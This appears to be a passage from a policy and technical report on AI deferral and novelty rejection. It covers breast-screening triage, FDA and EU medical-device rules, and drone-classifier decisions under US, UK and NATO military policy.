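Breast screening is well suited to trying deferral because the work is repetitive and most images are normal. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram and usually settle disagreements by further discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* adds that radiologists read hundreds of images a week and that programmes are short of staff.

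*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on existing mammograms in which AI cleared the normal ones without a radiologist, recalled women whose mammograms looked suspicious, and left moderate-risk mammograms to radiologists. Compared with screening by radiologists, this reduced their workload by 62.6 per cent and false positives by 25.1 per cent. The share of cancers detected was not significantly worse, within the margin the study allowed. In another simulation, AI cut the workload by more than half and identified many cancers that doctors had found only later.

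The amount of work AI can take over varies widely. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites Hickman and colleagues' finding that AI systems correctly identified between 17 and 91 per cent of normal mammograms. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* gives the same range as the reduction in radiologists' reading time, probably by mistake. The two quantities are different, because the remaining mammograms may take longer to read.

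An earlier system sorted slides from the Cytosponge, a device that collects cells from the oesophagus without an endoscope. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* describes how Gehrung and colleagues trained networks to check each slide's quality and look for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. They divided the slides into eight categories by the network's finding and confidence, and concluded that five of the eight needed no manual review. A pathologist who sees a slide's category knows part of the reason it needs review. The quality check may also identify a spoiled slide. But low confidence alone does not show whether a slide is ambiguous or unlike the training data.

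The three-way division has a more serious weakness, because the AI sorts mammograms by how suspicious they look, not by how unfamiliar they are. It might score an unfamiliar image as normal, and then no radiologist would read it. Gutbrod and colleagues tested a brain-scan network whose scores for "cognitively normal" were nearly the same on scans with stroke damage as on familiar scans. If a hospital let such a network clear normal scans, the network could also clear some patients with strokes. A separate novelty check would be especially useful here, and in the same study distance-based scores separated unfamiliar brain scans from familiar ones well.

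### Evidence from trials

The strongest evidence from breast screening concerns AI that helps radiologists. In interim results from MASAI, a randomised trial, radiologists using AI detected 20 per cent more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index*. This supports replacing some second readings, but the trial did not test AI that clears women without a radiologist.

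*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found that AI greatly reduced workload in randomised trials while cancer detection stayed the same or improved. Only one trial, in one country and with one AI system, showed improved detection. Audits that compared programmes before and after they introduced AI reported larger gains, but other changes over the same period could have contributed.

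At the end of that period, no trial had reported on deaths or on interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Screening can also detect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not by itself show that women are better off.

The review also warns against applying average results to a new programme. When AI systems read mammograms on their own, their average AUROC for detecting cancer was about 0.89, but the range expected in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. Neither publication year nor study type explained this variation. A deferral threshold that works in one programme may therefore miss too many cancers in another. The review recommends that each programme test the AI locally and keep monitoring it.

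### How clinicians treat deferred cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases that clinicians see. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. If the AI clears 6,000 mammograms and misses 2 cancers, the remaining 4,000 include 58 cancers. The cancer rate among the mammograms radiologists read therefore rises from 0.6 to 1.45 per cent. This might make radiologists more alert, or it might lead them to recall too many healthy women. They would also know that the AI had declined to clear each mammogram they received, which could influence their judgement.

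Simulations based on past readings cannot measure these effects, because the radiologists made those readings without knowing that an AI would later defer the case. The 25.1 per cent reduction in false positives might therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

Giving a reason for the deferral might help clinicians, but it could also mislead them. A radiologist who is told that a scan is novel might look more carefully for a rare disease, when the scan is novel because it came from a new scanner. To test whether reasons help, a trial would have to give some clinicians deferred cases with a reason and others the same cases without one, then compare their errors and reading times. It should also include some ordinary cases, to measure how much the deferral itself changes their decisions.

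### What the US FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its main draft guidance on this subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on 7 January 2025. It was still a draft in early October 2026, and FDA marks it "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. FDA has not promised a date, and its list of priorities also includes a document left over from the previous year.

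The draft does not legally require OOD detection or rejection. FDA writes that its guidance is not binding and that "should" means recommended, not required. Manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law. During a review, however, FDA can request any additional information it needs to evaluate a device, which could include evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

FDA recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs and list the compatible input devices and data acquisition procedures. For a network that reads brain scans, this could mean naming the MRI scanners and image types it accepts. As with the ODD limits of an aircraft system, software could check this list using the information stored with each scan. A novelty detector could then look for diseases and image faults that the list does not cover.

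FDA also asks who will use the device, how much of the work it automates and how its outputs fit into clinical practice. If users can adjust alert thresholds, manufacturers should explain who may change them, how users will know the current setting and how a change could affect decisions. If a device offers preset operating points, FDA asks for the performance range of each. The same questions would apply to a rejection threshold that hospitals can adjust, and the manufacturer should be able to show how many errors each setting lets through.

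The guidance covers monitoring throughout a device's life. The FDA warns that the systems supplying a device's inputs can change over time and affect its performance without users noticing, a problem called data drift. As in aviation, recording the rejection rate could help reveal this drift.

Retraining may be the right response to drift, and final FDA guidance can make this easier. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can specify future changes in a plan and ask FDA to authorise them in advance. If a manufacturer expects hospitals to adopt new scanners, it could include retraining on images from those scanners in the plan. It would not then need a new submission for each change that followed the plan.

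The binding US rules are more general. FDA's quality system regulation requires manufacturers to validate the design of certain devices, including by testing them under real or simulated conditions of use. A rule scheduled to take effect in February 2026 replaces most of the regulation's text with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. These general duties do not require novelty rejection, though it could help a manufacturer show that a device is safe. Rules for particular types of device can add requirements.

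Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from FDA's medical device rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that when FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, it removed a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. FDA also removed a discussion of decisions that clinicians have to make quickly. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the networks in this section would remain devices. Software that recommends treatment from patient records could more easily be exempt, and clinicians might then depend on it without FDA having reviewed how it handles unfamiliar patients.

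FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and on 18 August it issued a discussion paper on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no regulatory expectations. In it, FDA suggests judging risk by a device's clinical significance and autonomy, so an AI that clears scans on its own would face closer scrutiny than one that advises a radiologist.

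### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. Manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, manage its risks and monitor it after sale. Novelty rejection could reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis on an unfamiliar scan, but the regulation does not specifically require OOD detection or rejection.

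The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which generally include medical AI that an independent body must assess under the device rules. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but has no equivalent clause on OOD inputs.

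Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, disregard an output and stop the system. A clear warning that a scan is unfamiliar could help a clinician do this. The Act does not require the system to reject the scan, so a manufacturer could instead rely on good instructions, an image quality check and a clinician who reviews every result. Whether that is adequate would depend on the device and its intended use.

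These high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a manufacturer's duty to deal with unfamiliar scans comes mainly from the general safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation.

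## What can rejection do in military systems?

If the network in Cramer and Allen's example is used to guard a military base, its output may determine whether somebody fires at the balloon. Rejection can keep the network from classifying the balloon as a drone, but a person or another sensor still has to identify the object before it gets too close.

### What happens to the balloon

Suppose a sensor picks up objects 3 kilometres away and the defenders have to decide before the objects come within 1 kilometre. A drone flying at 40 metres per second leaves them 50 seconds, and a balloon drifting at 5 metres per second leaves nearly seven minutes. The table applies the two-score rule, with both thresholds at 0.7, to four ways the network might respond to the balloon.

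| Drone response | Bird response | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | Accepted as a drone | The system recommends or starts an attack. |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | Accepted as a bird | The system ignores the balloon. |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Rejected as novel | An operator tries to identify the object with a camera or another sensor. |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | Rejected as ambiguous | An operator looks for signs that separate drones from birds, such as wingbeats. |

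Ignoring the balloon is harmless unless it carries a camera or explosives. If the network rejects it as novel, the operator gets the right reason but still cannot assume that the object is safe, because the network could also reject a new model of enemy drone as novel. If the network rejects the balloon as ambiguous, the reason is wrong, and an operator trying to choose between a drone and a bird may not think of a third possibility.

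Cramer and Allen write that in weapons targeting, engineers might raise the thresholds and pass anything of "middling certainty" to a human reviewer. They do not say how long the reviewer would have. They also accept that a person may be unable to tell what an image or a radar pulse descriptor word (a short numerical record of one pulse) represents. Data from a second sensor would then be more useful than a reviewer looking at the same data.

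The reviewer would also receive false alarms. Cramer and Allen's network rejected 14 per cent of clean digits. At that rate, the reviewer would have to check 14 of every 100 ordinary drones and birds.

### No safe default

If a neural network rejects a camera image, an airliner can usually abandon the approach, and if it rejects a scan, a hospital can leave the scan for a radiologist. A military base under threat may have no safe fallback, because firing could kill people in a light aircraft and waiting could kill people on the ground.

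Let p be the probability that the object is an armed drone, F the cost of firing at something harmless and M the cost of missing a drone. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and holding fire has one of p × M, so firing costs less when

p > F / (F + M)

Near a civilian airport, a mistaken attack might be nine times as bad as a missed drone, which puts the threshold at 0.9. At a remote base already under attack, the ratio might be reversed, which puts the threshold at 0.1. An object with a 0.5 probability of being a drone would then call for opposite decisions in the two places. Commanders therefore have to decide in advance what happens to a rejected object if nobody identifies it in time. Cramer and Allen's advice to raise the thresholds accounts for false positives, but it would also slow the response to real drones.

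The time available affects the rejection threshold too. Suppose both kinds of error are equally serious, and an operator gets 5 per cent of rejected cases wrong with 50 seconds to decide but 30 per cent wrong with 10 seconds. By Chow's rule, the network should answer by itself when its probability is above 0.95 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. This makes sense only for familiar objects, since the network's probabilities mean little for an unfamiliar one such as a balloon. If an unfamiliar object is close, the operator has little time to decide, so neither the network nor the operator is reliable.

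### An opponent who chooses the inputs

An opponent can release balloons on purpose, whereas those near an airport usually drift past by chance. Suppose 30 balloons arrive with one drone of a new type, and the network correctly rejects all 31 objects as novel. An operator who has 50 seconds and needs 10 for each object can check five. If the objects arrive in random order, the chance that the drone is among those five is 5/31, or about 16 per cent.

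Better novelty detection makes this queue longer. A network that rejected only 80 per cent of the balloons would send the operator 24 instead of 30, but would label the other six as drones or birds, and the defenders might waste interceptors on them. It is better to keep the accurate detector and sort its rejections. Radar can measure speed without a neural network, so the system could put fast objects first and show a group of drifting ones as a single case. The opponent would then need decoys that fly like drones, which would probably cost more than balloons.

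An opponent can also try to avoid rejection. A drone built and flown to resemble a bird may produce features close to the bird centroid, where a distance-aware network is confident. Small manipulations of the input are another risk, and the evidence does not show that RBF networks withstand an attacker who knows how they work.

These tactics also make thresholds and miss rates based on past data less reliable, because an opponent can change the number and type of unfamiliar inputs overnight.

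### Tests on radar images

Cramer and Allen tested their network on digits and clothing, but not on drones, birds or balloons, so their results are little evidence of how it would handle a balloon on a military sensor.

*GEPC* (2026) includes a test closer to military use, with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces detailed images by day or night and in any weather. The images come from HRSID and SSDD, two public collections for ship detection. Patches that show only the sea count as familiar, and patches with at least one ship count as unfamiliar. The detector uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that was trained on ordinary photographs and not retrained on radar images. The researchers rescaled each patch separately and enlarged or cropped it to 256 by 256 pixels to suit the model.

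One comparison takes both the sea and the ships from HRSID. The other takes the sea from HRSID and the ships from SSDD, so a high score there would be hard to interpret, because the detector might be responding to the difference between the two collections rather than to the ship.

Both comparisons test whether a detector can tell that a ship is present, which is a different problem from the balloon's. A closer test would be to train a classifier on several types of ship, then show it an unknown type or a decoy. A detector could find every ship against open water and still fail to distinguish a new warship from a familiar freighter.

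Other public radar data do show military targets. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) cites two collections made for automatic target recognition, MSTAR and SAMPLE. SAMPLE pairs measured radar images with synthetic ones. This is useful because armed forces may have so few real images of an opponent's equipment that they have to train on simulations. A network trained on simulations should ideally accept a real image of a known vehicle but reject one of a new vehicle. A detector that responds mainly to the difference between simulated and real images would reject both.

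Public image collections can help engineers compare methods and discard weak ones, but they are a poor basis for estimating a miss rate in combat, where crews hide their vehicles, jam sensors and use equipment that nobody has photographed. Armed forces can fill some of these gaps with secret data, but outsiders then cannot check the results. If a military network is trained on public data, an opponent could also train a similar network on the same images and use it to look for inputs that cause mistakes.

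### What US policy requires

The main US text on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to Edwards (2023), it is meant to prevent unintended engagements by reducing failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Shooting at a balloon because a network misclassified it as a drone would seem to be such an engagement.

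DoD Directive 3000.09 requires developers to rigorously verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software and test the whole system under realistic conditions, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2025). Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. However, people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

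Novelty rejection could support this last duty by warning the operator that an object is unfamiliar. The warning gives the operator a reason to intervene, which a confident "drone" label does not. But the warning helps only if the weapon waits for the operator's response or the operator has time to stop it.

A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system or cover science and technology work (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

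These requirements may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed yearly after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive could cover a drone classifier that formed part of such software, even if another unit fired the weapon.

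US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Rejection would matter more in such systems, because it might be the only point at which they stopped for human input. A Pentagon official said, however, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill would keep humans in authority over lethal force if it became law (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

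### Faster approval and uneven monitoring

The Pentagon is trying to shorten approvals for counter-drone systems. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Officials can grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, so some details may differ (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

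A new location can be a material change for a neural network even if the equipment and its purpose stay the same. A classifier trained at a desert base might perform badly at a coastal base with many gulls. A sharp rise in its rejection rate after the move would be evidence that the earlier tests no longer apply. However, delaying its use can lead to deaths when a base has no defence against drones.

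This works only if somebody monitors the rejection rate. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets, and published the results on 14 October 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, which encourage such monitoring but are not binding. Some projects were still at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of the more than 300 under way.

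### What UK and NATO policy require

British policy deals more directly with unfamiliar inputs. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry, including software that recognises objects in surveillance data. It uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended ones.

One compulsory duty comes close to requiring rejection. Project teams must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design". A balloon near a base is reasonably expected even if the training data contain only drones and birds, so a team would have to decide how the system should respond to one and show that the response works. Rejection would be acceptable if the operator could handle it. The ministry recognises that teams are unlikely to identify every input outside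 the design, and the duty does not cover objects that nobody could reasonably expect.

Teams must also define the operating context and explain it to operators and those responsible for the risk. They must limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function. For example, a drone classifier might be allowed to recommend an attack only inside a closed airspace, so that misidentifying a balloon elsewhere would not lead to an attack.

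Teams must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the consequences of failure. Where existing targets are acceptable, the ministry suggests that a new system could show performance "globally at least equivalent" to them. Comparing only total error rates could hide a problem with unfamiliar objects. For example, a network that misidentifies 20 of 1,000 objects has a lower total error rate than operators who misidentify 30, even if the network's errors include all ten balloons in the test.

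Operators need to understand a system well enough to use it responsibly, and teams must work out how much each group of people involved needs to understand. The ministry accepts that individual decisions may be impossible to explain in human terms, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. An operator should therefore know that the network may mistake a balloon for a drone, but the system does not necessarily have to explain each rejection.

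The policy also requires teams to analyse reasonable security threats and report known weaknesses to the person responsible for the risk. When the ministry buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system, teams must identify the "military delta", the difference between its original operating conditions and the military ones, and test how far performance falls. An airport's drone patrol, for instance, may never have encountered deliberate decoys.

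These duties are not yet fully applied in practice. The ministry says the policy is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. Project teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk.

NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024, are much more general. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This wording includes no test for a balloon or any other unfamiliar input.

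### Policy and airworthiness

These policies govern how armed forces develop and use AI, while airworthiness certification addresses whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Meeting one set of requirements does not meet the other, and an airworthy interceptor could still attack the wrong object. A drone classifier in a ground station has to follow weapons and AI policy but may need no airworthiness approval. If the same network steers an interceptor, its errors would also matter for airworthiness, because mistaking a balloon for a drone could send the aircraft into a dangerous turn.

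British policy refers developers to separate defence standards for safety. Def Stan 00-055 covers safety-related software, including machine learning, and Def Stan 00-056 covers safety management for the wider system. Tests of novelty rejection could support a safety case under these standards and help meet the policy duty on unexpected inputs. The safety case would also have to show what the aircraft does after a rejection.

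On 22 September 2026, Dassault Aviation announced that it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on a Rafale fighter, according to Shephard Media's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds*. Dassault developed one algorithm itself and the other with the French electronics manufacturer Thales. The announcement does not establish that either algorithm can recognise an unfamiliar input, or that the French authorities have approved it for service.
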